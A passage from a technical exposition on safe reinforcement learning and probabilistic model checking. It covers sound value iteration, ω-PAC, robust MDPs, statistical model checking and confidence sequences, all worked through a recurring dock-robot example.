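These equations have many solutions, because they all hold whenever d, c and g share the same value v between 0 and 1. A solution such as v = 0.3 is circular, since the dock has a risk of 0.3 only because the corridor does, and the corridor has it only because the dock and the goal do. The true β is the smallest solution, which here is 0 for d, c and g.

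Value iteration finds this smallest solution. It starts with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of its equation. After k rounds, the value of s is the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within k steps. For the dock robot, the first round changes nothing, so the starting values are already exact. Inserting them into the corridor's equation gives a risk of 0.1 for fast and 0 for slow. A shield can use such risks to decide which actions to allow.

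### Why a safety claim needs an upper bound

Value iteration usually doesn't reach the exact value in a finite number of rounds. For example, starting from the dock, the policy that always goes and always chooses fast eventually falls with probability 1. After 29 rounds, enough for ten attempts, value iteration gives only 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Every intermediate result is too low because it leaves out later falls. A designer who accepted risks up to 0.7 would wrongly approve this policy after 29 rounds.

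The usual rule stops the iteration when no value has changed by more than some threshold, but the error can still be much larger than that threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the iteration stops when the value at the dock is 0.90 instead of 1, so the error is about ten times the threshold. If fast led to the pit with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the threshold were 10⁻⁶, the iteration would stop after one round and give a risk of 0 at the dock, although the true risk would still be 1.

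Graph analysis would catch both of these errors because it can identify states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, but it can't catch errors in values between 0 and 1. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) gave a small MDP with a true value of 0.75 to PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers (programs that compute such probabilities from a model). With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248.

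Interval iteration solves this by running a second iteration from above, starting at 1. The true value always lies between the two bounds, and the computation stops when they are close enough. For the always-fast policy, the bounds after ten attempts are 0.65 and 1, so the designer can see that the result isn't precise enough yet. Interval iteration can take many rounds. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, it was correct but needed about 300,000.

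As in Brázdil and colleagues' work, the upper bound can get stuck in regions where the agent can circulate forever. If it starts at 1 for the dock robot's β, it stays there, because 1 is one of the circular solutions. For minimum probabilities, the remedy is to use the graph to find the states with value 0 and fix them at 0 first. For maximum probabilities, one must also merge each such region into a single state. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) likewise can guarantee that its lower and upper bounds meet only when no such regions remain, apart from the final states.

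Sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's method, computes an upper bound on a fixed policy's risk from two easily computed quantities. Let r(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state from s within k steps, and h(s) the probability that the outcome is still open after k steps. Let u be the highest true risk among the open states, and s* a state with that risk. Then u ≤ r(s*) + h(s*)u, so u ≤ r(s*)/(1 − h(s*)). Because s* is unknown, the algorithm takes the largest value of r(s)/(1 − h(s)) over all open states. The smallest value gives a lower bound in the same way.

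Under the always-fast policy with k = 3, the robot makes exactly one attempt from any of d, c and g. In each case r = 0.1 and h = 0.9, so every ratio is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Both bounds are 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, so three steps give the exact answer. Usually the ratios differ between states and the bounds converge more slowly. The method also extends to choosing the best policy, and in the 2018 experiments it was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

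*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) takes a simpler approach. It runs ordinary value iteration, adds a little to each result to guess an upper bound, and tests the guess by applying the Bellman equation once more. If no value goes up, the guess is valid, because further rounds can only lower the values and can never take them below the smallest solution. In the paper's example, the true value is 0.5. The first guess is 0.47, and the next round raises it to 0.476, so the algorithm rejects it and continues iterating from below. A later guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519, which confirms that it is an upper bound.

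With this test, anyone who has the model can verify a claimed upper bound on the risk in one pass, without trusting the program that produced it. For the dock robot, the guess of 0.01 for d, c and g passes, so a policy with a risk of at most 1% exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need such an upper bound for their shield. They report that none of interval, sound and optimistic value iteration is clearly the fastest overall. Linear programming can solve the equations exactly in polynomial time, but they consider it inefficient in practice.

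### Reducing liveness to reachability

A low β does not imply progress, since waiting at the dock is as safe as going slowly. For liveness, the computation uses end components, as in Fu and Topcu's algorithm. An end component is a set of states whose allowed actions keep the agent inside the set and let it reach every state from every other. Under any policy, an infinite run eventually stays in some end component with probability 1, so it is enough to maximise the probability of reaching an accepting one.

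The algorithm for finding the largest end components first divides the graph into regions whose states can all reach each other. It then deletes every action that may leave its region, along with any state that has no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. For the dock robot, the regions are {d, c, g} and {x}. The action fast may lead from the first region to the second, so the algorithm deletes it. The remaining actions still connect d, c and g, and the search ends.

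In the product MDP for G¬x ∧ GF g, the component {d, c, g} is accepting because it contains a marked state, which the robot enters at the goal. The component {x} has no marked state, because the automaton is in its trap. The robot starts inside the accepting component, so it can satisfy the specification with probability 1.

The robot still needs the right policy once it is in the component, since it could also stay there by waiting forever. It can pick at random among the allowed actions, which makes it visit every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. Alternatively, it can take, in each state, an action that may bring it closer to a marked state. This gives the actions go, slow and return.

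Reaching an accepting component can require a risk that a purely safe policy would avoid. Suppose the robot arrives in a lorry and can leave it in two ways. If it jumps, it lands at the dock with probability 0.97 and in the pit with probability 0.03. If it takes a lift, it reaches the dock with probability 0.95 and is otherwise locked in a storeroom forever. The lift has β = 0, but it satisfies the whole specification with probability 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the jump. A designer who considers the pit worse than the storeroom needs a separate limit on the risk of falling into the pit, because the satisfaction probability counts both failures equally.

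### The ω-PAC algorithm

When the probabilities are unknown, Perez and colleagues combine dynamic programming with exploration in ω-PAC, which needs the ε-recurrence time T. The algorithm counts how often it has tried each pair of a state and an action. A pair is known once it has k samples, and unknown before that. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Build a model. For known pairs, use the observed frequencies. Let every unknown pair lead to an imaginary accepting sink, a state in which the specification is satisfied forever.
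2. Compute the best policy on this model.
3. Run the policy on the real system for T steps from the initial state, and update the counts.
4. Stop if the policy can visit only known pairs within T steps. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The imaginary sink makes the robot explore. At first, every policy for the dock robot appears to succeed with probability 1. Suppose the first policy waits. After k tries, waiting leads only back to the dock in the model, so going looks better than waiting. If the next policy chooses *fast* in the corridor, the robot follows it until that pair is known too. The model then includes the risk of the pit, so *slow*, which is still unknown, looks better. Once *slow* and *return* are known, the policy that always goes slowly has an estimated satisfaction probability of 1, and the algorithm stops.

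The proof adds up the model's errors over T steps. If each estimated probability is within ε/(|S|T) of the true value, the error is at most ε/T per step and ε in total. Within T steps, the run has also shown its final behaviour with probability at least 1 − ε. Perez and colleagues conclude that the satisfaction probability of any policy that always takes the same action in the same state differs by at most 3ε between the model and the real system. The model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one by up to 3ε each, so the chosen policy is within 6ε of optimal.

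The required number of samples per pair is

k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²).

For the dock robot, with four states, at most two actions in each, T = 87 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 140 million. If the algorithm happens to choose fast before slow, it will send the robot into the pit about 14 million times. The policy is then guaranteed only to be within 0.3 of optimal.

A second theorem limits how long the algorithm can perform badly while it learns. If the current policy is far from optimal, its apparent success must come from unknown pairs, so the robot has a good chance of visiting one within T steps, and it can make at most k|S||A| such visits. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm therefore follows a policy that isn't within 9ε of optimal for at most on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exact bound for the dock robot is about 19 trillion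 steps.

In practice, runs need far fewer samples than the formula requires. In the 2023 experiments, ω-PAC took about 40 minutes on the gridworld with 12 product states, for which the formula required about 71 million samples per pair. Perez and colleagues never saw a run return a suboptimal policy. They also tried smaller values of k on a chain of eight states, with 20 runs for each value, and found that a small k was usually enough. But a designer who lowers k because of such results loses the guarantee.

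### Confidence sets and robust MDPs

ω-PAC treats the estimates for known pairs as exact and relies on a large k to keep the errors small. A method can instead keep a range for each probability. An MDP with such ranges is an interval MDP, a common kind of robust MDP.

Suppose an action can lead to the pit, to a ledge from which the robot falls half the time, or to the dock, which has no risk. The data support these ranges:

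| Next state | Risk from there | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Ledge | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Dock | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

To find the worst case, one first gives each next state its lowest probability, which leaves 0.23 to distribute. This remainder goes to the pit up to its upper bound, then to the ledge up to its upper bound, and then to the dock. The resulting probabilities are 0.08, 0.20 and 0.72, which give a risk of 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.18. Distributing the remainder in the opposite order gives the best case, a risk of 0.06. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a software package for such models, supports both the pessimistic and the optimistic calculation.

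For safety, the pessimistic one is the right choice. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robust MDP as a game in which the agent chooses the action and an adversary then chooses the probabilities from the allowed set. The robust Bellman equation is

β(s) = minₐ max_μ Σₛ′ μ(s′) β(s′),

where μ ranges over the distributions allowed for s and a, and β is again 1 for bad states. If the true probabilities lie in the allowed sets, the solution is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in the real system, and some policy keeps the risk at or below it.

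The ranges are computed from counts. If n tries of an action never lead to a certain state, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for an unknown probability, runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). If the dock robot has waited 100 times and always stayed at the dock, the upper end is 0.036. The adversary can then send it to the pit with probability 0.036 at every step, so the worst-case risk of waiting over an infinite horizon is 1. The worst-case risk is still 1 after a million such tries, when the upper end is about 0.000004.

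Knowledge of the graph fixes this by setting impossible transitions to exactly 0. A known p_min also works. If the lower bounds for the outcomes already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, there is no room for another outcome. With p_min = 0.1, 100 waits are enough, because the lower bound for staying at the dock is 0.964. The slow action needs about 400 tries, since the lower bounds for its two outcomes must together exceed 0.9. (For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval must be wider.)

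Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested the effect of these ranges on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and Pacman. They took from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action and built shields from the resulting models. With few or moderate samples, shields based on the raw frequencies often violated the required safety probability, while shields based on ranges met it but earned less reward. With too few samples, the worst case was so bad that no shield met the requirement. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, which is too few to detect small violations, so the guarantee rests on the proof.

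### Regret-free learning for LTL

The optimistic calculation is useful for exploration. Majumdar and colleagues use it in a reach-avoid algorithm whose average regret per episode tends to 0. At the start of each episode, the algorithm collects all transition probabilities that are compatible with the data so far. For a state-action pair with N samples, these probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Value iteration then maximises over both the actions and these probabilities. The resulting policy is the best one for the most favourable system compatible with the data, so the robot tries an action until the data show that it is worse than the alternatives.

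Each episode has a deadline, because a policy based on a wrong model may never reach the goal. In episode k, the deadline is the smallest number of steps n ≥ 2 such that, under the optimistic model, the probability of not reaching the goal within n steps is at most k^(−1/q) from every state. The designer chooses the integer q. If the robot enters a bad state, it returns to the start and the episode continues.

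In one example, the dock robot must reach the goal while avoiding the pit, the model is already correct, and the policy always goes slowly. With q = 2, the limit in episode 100 is 0.1 and the deadline is 9 steps, which is enough for a return from the pit and four attempts. In episode 10,000, the limit is 0.01 and the deadline is 15 steps.

An episode is fast if it reaches the goal by its deadline and slow otherwise. The regret of a slow episode is at most 1. If the model is right, episode k is slow with probability at most 1/√k, and these probabilities sum to about 2√K over K episodes. Errors in the model add more slow episodes, but the number of these also grows more slowly than K. The regret of a fast episode depends on how far the optimistic model is from the truth, and this gap shrinks as data accumulate. Majumdar and colleagues prove that the total regret is of order √K, up to logarithmic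 factors, so the average regret per episode falls roughly as 1/√K.

The constants are large, as they are for ω-PAC. Regret over K episodes is at most K, since each episode contributes at most 1. For a system with four states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proven bound falls below K only after about eight trillion episodes. Most of that number comes from the worst-case limit on episode length, which again contains the factor p_min^|S|. On a gridworld, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

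To reduce a general LTL formula to a reach-avoid problem, the algorithm makes the accepting end components of the product the goal and the non-accepting ones the bad set. This is correct only if the agent can't leave a non-accepting component, and Majumdar and colleagues' definition of an end component requires this. Under the usual definition, a non-accepting component can be a hall where the robot may wait for any length of time before moving on, so marking the hall as bad would rule out good policies.

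In both ω-PAC and this algorithm, optimism leads the robot to try a dangerous action because it has little data on that action. A robot that plans with a robust model avoids the action for the same reason. A robot that must be safe from its first step therefore needs pessimistic values to rule out unsafe actions, and can use optimistic values only to choose among the rest.

### Models with known and unknown parts

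Designers often know some parts of a system well. Lennartson and Jia propose building the model from modules, each a small MDP. The designer supplies some modules, and the learner estimates the others from data.

A composition rule joins the modules. If two modules share an action, they move together and their transition probabilities multiply. If an action belongs to only one module, the other stays in its current state. A combined state is forbidden if any of its parts is forbidden, but it counts as a goal only if all its parts are goals.

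This difference makes safety easier to handle locally. Starting from a forbidden state, one can work backwards within a single module, removing every action that might lead there and then every state with no safe action left. This requires only the graph of that module. In Lennartson and Jia's 12-state example, it removes the route with the 0.1 risk before learning begins, leaving only the liveness requirement. They also note that, for safety alone, chance outcomes can be treated as events that the controller can't prevent. The algorithms of supervisory control theory, an older field that studies such events, can therefore be applied to MDPs.

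Suppose the dock robot must pass through a door to enter the corridor, and another company controls the door. The designer knows the robot's graph and can remove *fast* without any data about the door. Whether the robot reaches the goal infinitely often depends on how often the door opens, so the designer must analyze both modules together to establish liveness.

Local analysis can also cause a problem that only a joint analysis reveals. If the slow action needs a signal from the other module, and that signal can fail while the robot is in the corridor, then removing the fast action may leave the robot safe but stuck, with no action available.

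### Large models and large automata

Dynamic programming must store a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of modules. Ten modules with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combined states. Lennartson and Jia put the limit for a look-up table at about 10⁶ to 10⁸ state-action pairs. Checking the ten modules separately for safety involves only 100 states, but a joint liveness analysis may need all 10¹⁰.

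The automaton multiplies this number again. Consider the formula "at some point p holds, and q holds exactly 20 steps later". A deterministic automaton must record at which of the last 20 steps p was true, which takes about 2²⁰, or a million, states. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the total time needed to check an MDP is polynomial in its size but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Short formulas, such as the dock robot's, cause no difficulty, so the designer can often avoid the problem by leaving exact delays and long lists of conditions out of the specification.

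The sample bounds are also larger because they apply to the product. ω-PAC's bound grows with the cube of the number of product states. The automaton's transitions are known, so an implementation can share data between product states that have the same system state, but the general bound doesn't account for this sharing.

### Continuous states and controlled invariant sets

A real robot has continuous positions and speeds, so it never visits exactly the same state twice and can't count transitions from each one. To learn anything, it must assume that similar states behave similarly.

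*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption precise. In a linear MDP, a known list of d features describes each state and action, and every transition probability is a weighted sum of these features. The learner only has to estimate the weights, so data from one state help it estimate transitions from others. The features must also change by at most L per unit of distance.

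The aim is to find a set of states in which the system can remain. A set is an (N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from each of its states, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm starts with all states that the designer considers safe and works backwards from step N. At each step, it estimates the probability of staying inside under the best action and subtracts a margin for statistical error. At the end of this backward pass, it discards the states whose estimate is below 1 − ε. Staying inside this smaller set is harder, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until it discards no more states.

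Computing a value for every continuous state is impossible, so Hashimoto and colleagues use a grid with spacing h and subtract a further dLh at each backward step. If d = 10, L = 1, N = 10 and ε = 0.05, the ten subtractions must add up to at most 0.05 even with unlimited data, so h can be at most 0.0005. A region of side 1 then needs about 2,000 grid points in each dimension, or 16 trillion in four dimensions. The linear structure reduces the data needed, but not the size of this grid.

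If the algorithm uses the same samples to find a set and to certify it, it will favour sets that look good by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore find a candidate with one dataset and test it with an independent one. They describe their online procedure without the second dataset as a practical template rather than a guaranteed method. The robot also needs a small safe set to start from, so this approach can enlarge existing safety knowledge but not create it.

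The guarantee covers only N steps. If the system is still inside the set after that, the guarantee applies for another N steps, but the risks accumulate. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of remaining inside for 100 such periods is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it tends to 0 as the number of periods grows. For the dock robot, {d, c, g} qualifies for N = 1 and ε = 0.1 even if fast is the only action in the corridor, but a robot that keeps choosing fast will eventually fall.

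## Estimating values from sampled runs

Dynamic programming computes a value for every state, even if the designer only wants to know how well one policy performs from one starting state. To estimate that single value with Monte Carlo estimation, the designer runs the policy from that state many times, records 1 for each run that satisfies the specification and 0 for each run that doesn't, and takes the average. This needs no transition probabilities, and the number of runs required for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states.

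Verification researchers call this approach statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, note that a tool can sample runs from a compact description of a system using constant memory. The approach also works for non-Markovian systems because it uses only the outcomes of whole runs.

### Whole runs or other estimates

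Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the family that includes Q-learning, also works from samples, but it updates its estimates during a run rather than at the end. After a transition from s to s′, it moves the estimate for s a little towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for s′. Like dynamic programming, it bootstraps, meaning it updates one estimate using another.

Bootstrapping can introduce bias. Suppose the dock robot always goes slowly, and a TD learner without discounting estimates the probability of ever falling into the pit. If its initial estimates for the dock, the corridor and the goal are all 0.3, every transition is between states valued at 0.3, so the learner never changes its estimates. It is stuck in one of the circular solutions that are also a problem for value iteration. A Monte Carlo estimate doesn't use initial values, so after any number of runs without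 a fall it is 0, which is correct.

Bootstrapping helps because it lets states share data. Suppose the robot must reach the goal once and always chooses fast, which succeeds with probability 0.9. It has made 1,000 runs from the dock and five from a new charging station that leads straight to the dock. The Monte Carlo estimate for the station uses only those five runs and has a standard error of 0.13. A bootstrapping learner can give the station the dock's estimated value, which has a standard error of about 0.01.

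### Truncation error and sampling error

Because no simulation can complete an infinite run, Perez and colleagues describe an estimator that evaluates a fixed policy from C runs of T steps, where T is the ε-recurrence time (the length by which a run has very probably shown its final behaviour). For each run, the estimator builds a graph of the transitions that occurred and finds the set of states in which the run appears to have settled. The run counts as a success if this set meets the acceptance condition, for example by containing a marked state. The estimate is the fraction of runs that succeed.

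This estimate has two kinds of error. Truncation error arises because some runs haven't settled after T steps, so the estimator may classify them wrongly. By the definition of T, this happens with probability at most ε, so the expected estimate is within ε of the true satisfaction probability. Sampling error arises because C is finite. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the estimate differs from its own expected value by more than ε′:

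P(error > ε′) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε′²C).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives C ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε′²). For a sampling error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 runs. If ε is also 0.05, truncation adds at most another 0.05, so the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability.

The dock robot that always goes fast has a true satisfaction probability of 0. With T = 87, the 738 runs take about 64,000 steps in total. Each run contains up to 29 trips, and the robot survives all of them in 4.7% of runs. These runs seem to have settled in a loop through the goal, so the expected estimate is 0.047 instead of 0.

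More runs reduce the sampling error but not the error from truncating each run. If each run lasted 30 steps, about 35% of runs would survive all ten trips. A million such runs would bring the sampling error below 0.002, but the estimate would still be about 0.35. Truncation can also make an estimate too low. If a slow robot has failed every attempt by the time the run is cut off, it appears to be stuck in a loop between the dock and the corridor, even though it would reach the goal later.

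### What a finite run can establish

The effect of truncation depends on the specification. Counting every run without a fall as a success can only overestimate safety, because a fall may still come later. Counting only the runs that have reached the goal can only underestimate the probability of eventually reaching it, because other runs may still reach it later. For GF g, a finite run alone is not enough to tell whether the requirement is met.

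If the designer knows the system's graph, the simulation can close this gap by stopping as soon as the run enters a BSCC, a set of states the run will never leave under the policy. Budde and colleagues report that in most verification models, each BSCC that matters for reachability is a single state, which makes the check simple. In general, the simulator has to store which states it has visited, which can take as much memory as the full model.

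If the designer knows only p_min, a statistical test can replace the graph. Ashok and colleagues let the run continue until any transition out of the set would very probably have appeared. For the slow dock robot with p_min = 0.1, the loop has three state-action pairs. The test requires 39 tries per pair if each is allowed an error probability of 0.05/3, which takes about 195 steps on average. The worst-case bound on the recurrence time, computed from the same p_min, was about 295,000 steps. Testing each run as it unfolds takes far fewer steps than fixing a length in advance that would be enough for any system.

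The test can still be wrong. A fast robot has a 1.6% chance of surviving 39 visits to the corridor, and it would then appear safe.

### Bounding the best policy

Estimating one policy's value doesn't show how much better another policy could be. A designer could test every policy separately, but a system with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million policies that choose one fixed action per state. Keeping every sampling error below 0.05 with 95% confidence overall would take 3,511 runs per policy, or about 3.7 billion runs in total.

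Methods that bound the best policy's success probability reuse each observed transition for every policy that takes the same action in the same state. Ashok and colleagues count how often each action led to each next state and subtract a margin from the observed frequency, which gives a lower bound on each transition probability. For each state and action, these lower bounds add up to less than 1. The remaining probability counts as failure in the lower bound on the success probability and as success in the upper bound.

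In one example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. Suppose one of the first five tries reaches the goal and four reach the dead end. With an error probability of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the bounds are roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The earlier algorithm in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* would need more than a billion steps here before its first update.

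The bounds are "anytime" bounds, which means the user can stop the computation at any time and still get a valid interval. The algorithm alternates between sampling and computing bounds. It allows an error probability of δ/2 for the first set of bounds, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, so the total never exceeds δ.

In 2019, Ashok and colleagues ran this algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks. Given the number of next states for each action, it produced bounds within 0.01 of each other on 15 of them. Given only p_min, it produced bounds within 0.1 of each other on six, and on five the bounds were still 0 and 1. On one benchmark, a consensus protocol with 272 states, the gap between the bounds was 0.009 in the first setting and 0.17 in the second. The older algorithm would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps on that benchmark before its first update.

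### Checking the results repeatedly

Dividing δ in this way keeps the guarantee valid when the designer uses the data to decide when to stop sampling. A standard 95% confidence interval is reliable if the designer fixes the number of samples in advance, but the 95% no longer applies if the designer keeps sampling until the interval looks narrow enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some transition probabilities, the standard intervals are certain to exclude the true value at some point if one keeps recomputing them forever.

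They identify this error in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on the subject. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative, though, that they could not find a case where the existing programs based on it reliably failed. They include Perez and colleagues' ω-PAC among the affected work, but this objection doesn't seem to apply to it, because ω-PAC estimates each state-action pair from exactly k samples, with k fixed in advance, and divides δ among the pairs.

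Kueffner and colleagues' remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the sampling continues. One way to build it is to keep a running product, starting at 1, for each candidate value q of a transition probability. Before each sample, one uses the data so far to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the sample, one multiplies the product by the probability assigned to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is the true value, the expected product stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the product ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At each step, the interval consists of the candidates whose products have never exceeded 1/δ.

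Their best method applies this idea to all next states of an action at once and bounds the action's value directly. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes how earlier methods divide the error probability evenly among all transitions and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on benchmark models with known graphs. On average, their new method needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method on each model, while their reimplementation of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm needed 50 times as many. The savings apply to learning in a simulator, since the method deliberately explores unsafe states.

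### Rare violations

Common statistical methods are least reliable when violations are very rare, as they should be under a safe policy. Budde and colleagues found that many tools use confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, which miss the true value more often than their stated error rate. The textbook 95% interval is the observed frequency of violations plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. If no run fails, the estimated standard error is 0, so the interval contains only 0 and the policy appears perfectly safe. For example, if a policy fails in 1% of runs and the designer tests it 50 times, there is a 61% chance that no run fails and the interval excludes the true value.

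Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is always valid. With its one-sided version, the number of runs without a failure needed to support a claimed failure rate equals the number of tries needed to rule out a transition of that probability. For a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, both numbers are 2,995, while Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million runs.

These numbers apply only if the designer fixes the number of runs in advance. A designer who wants to check the result after every run can use a confidence sequence, which requires more runs. The last column of the table uses one of the betting methods that Kueffner and colleagues tested, starting from a uniform prior.

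| Claimed failure rate per run | Clean runs, number fixed in advance | Clean runs, checking after each one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 984 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 12,400 |
| 0.0001% | about 3.0 million | about 19.8 million |

A policy can be better than claimed and still fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the claimed 0.1%, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 2,995 runs will fail. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs, but the designer has to choose this plan before seeing the data. Adding runs only after a failure is another case of choosing when to stop based on the data.

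The claimed rate also applies only to runs of the tested length, and the risk accumulates over longer ones.

Two techniques reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of rare failures in simulation. Brázdil and colleagues mention both but leave rare events to future work. The first, importance sampling, makes the failure more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate. Suppose the action "fast" leads to the pit with probability 10⁻⁶. The simulator raises this to 0.5 and counts each fall as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 0.000002 of a fall. After 100 trips, the estimate has a relative standard error of 10%, for which ordinary sampling would need about 100 million trips. The correction requires the true transition probability, so importance sampling can't be used to find a danger that is missing from the model. A poor choice of new probabilities can also make another route to failure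 even rarer in the simulator.

The second technique, importance splitting, divides the route to failure into stages. Suppose the room behind the row of 20 doors is dangerous and ordinary sampling reaches it only once in about a million attempts. With splitting, the simulator saves the state whenever a run passes a door and starts many new runs from there. With 1,000 tries at each door, or 20,000 in all, the product of the 20 observed fractions estimates the probability of reaching the room with a relative standard error of about 14%. The method needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities. Splitting doesn't help with the dock robot's pit, because a single transition leads there, with no intermediate stage to save.

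### Improving a policy from whole runs

Monte Carlo estimates can also guide learning. In first-visit Monte Carlo control, the learner keeps an average result for each state-action pair, counting only the pair's first occurrence in each run because later ones are not independent of it. After each run, the learner updates these averages and shifts the policy toward the actions with the best averages, while still exploring.

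Suppose the dock robot must reach the goal once without falling, and at first picks fast and slow equally often in the corridor. Runs in which it first picks fast succeed with probability 0.9, compared with 0.967 for slow, because a failed slow attempt only means another try. The learner therefore shifts towards slow, which further raises the average success rate of runs in which it first picks slow.

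The full specification is harder because exploration makes a fall almost certain in a long run. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, a robot that prefers slow still has a 0.5% risk of falling on each visit to the corridor. In a run of 300 steps, with about 120 visits, picking fast on the first visit lowers the probability of survival from 55% to 50%. In a run of 3,000 steps, the same choice lowers it from 0.25% to 0.22%, a difference that would take a huge number of runs to detect. Over an infinite run, both probabilities are 0. Longer runs reduce truncation error but make it harder to tell which action is better, unless the learner explores less and less.

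Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy πθ has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learner changes them in the direction that increases the expected return J. If R is the return of a whole run, then

∇J(θ) = E[R · Σₜ ∇ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)].

The transition probabilities do not appear because they do not depend on θ, so sampled runs are enough to estimate the gradient without bias. If R is 1 for a run that satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, each successful run makes all the actions taken in it more likely.

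The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose the robot picks fast and slow equally often and each run contains 100 corridor visits. Only 0.6% of runs survive, and the others leave the policy unchanged. In the surviving runs, only 53% of the corridor choices are slow, so nearly half of the actions the update reinforces are fast ones that the robot survived by luck. Subtracting the average return from R reduces the noise without adding bias, but the learner must still infer from one result which of 100 choices mattered. Rewards derived from the specification's automaton can give the learner earlier feedback.

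### Tree search guided by a specification

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't try to learn a policy for every state. It uses simulated runs to choose the next action, takes that action, and starts again from the new state. This requires a simulator that can start from the current state. The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures up to a fixed depth H. At each node, it selects the action a with the highest value of

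average result of a + C √(ln N / Nₐ),

where N is the number of visits to the node, Nₐ is the number of times it has tried a there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions with few tries. When the search reaches a new node, it estimates the node's value from random runs and then updates the averages along the path back to the root.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) uses a formal specification in two parts of the search. Selection advice keeps an action in the tree only if the agent can guarantee the specification after taking it, whatever the outcomes. A solver for logical formulas checks whether, for every outcome of the action, there is a next action such that, for every outcome of that action, and so on, the run stays safe. Simulation advice restricts the random runs to those that satisfy the specification.

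They prove that the expected error of the value at the root is still of order (ln n)/n after n iterations, and that the probability of choosing a suboptimal action tends to 0. The agent must be able to enforce the selection advice, and the advice must not exclude the optimal actions. Both results concern the best total reward over H steps, so they don't cover liveness beyond that horizon.

Simulation advice needs no such conditions, although it can be misleading at first. If the dock robot's random runs exclude those with a fall, fast appears to reach the goal every time, so it looks better than slow. The proof still holds because the tree uses the true transition probabilities, and the first estimates matter less as the search continues.

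Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man, in which the player must eat all the food while avoiding ghosts. The smaller of their two grids has about 10¹⁶ states, far too many for dynamic programming. The search looked ten steps ahead, with 100 iterations per move and 100 random runs for each new node. The table shows the percentage of 100 games won on the small grid against four randomly moving ghosts.

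| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 17% |
| With selection advice | 25% |
| With simulation advice | 71% |
| With both | 85% |
| Humans | 44% |

The version with both kinds of advice took about three times as long per move. Given the same time, plain search won 26% of games, so the extra computation explains little of the improvement. When one of the four ghosts usually chased the player, using both kinds of advice raised the win rate from 11% to 33%.

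Most of the gain came from simulation advice, which does not guarantee safety. The selection advice ensured safety for only the next three steps, and the program dropped it whenever no safe choice existed. Pac-Man could therefore reach a position where every route was dangerous, and it still lost 15% of games in the easier setting.

Quantitative advice is useful even when no action is completely safe. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes computing, for each action, the highest probability of staying safe for the next H steps, and allowing only actions whose probability is close to the best. The calculation can ignore the food and everything more than H steps away, so it needs a much smaller model than one of the whole game.

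## Turning a specification into rewards for model-free learning

Q-learning maximises discounted reward, so a designer must express a specification as rewards before using Q-learning to pursue it. The program runs the automaton alongside the environment, as in the product MDP, and gives a reward whenever the automaton is in a marked state.

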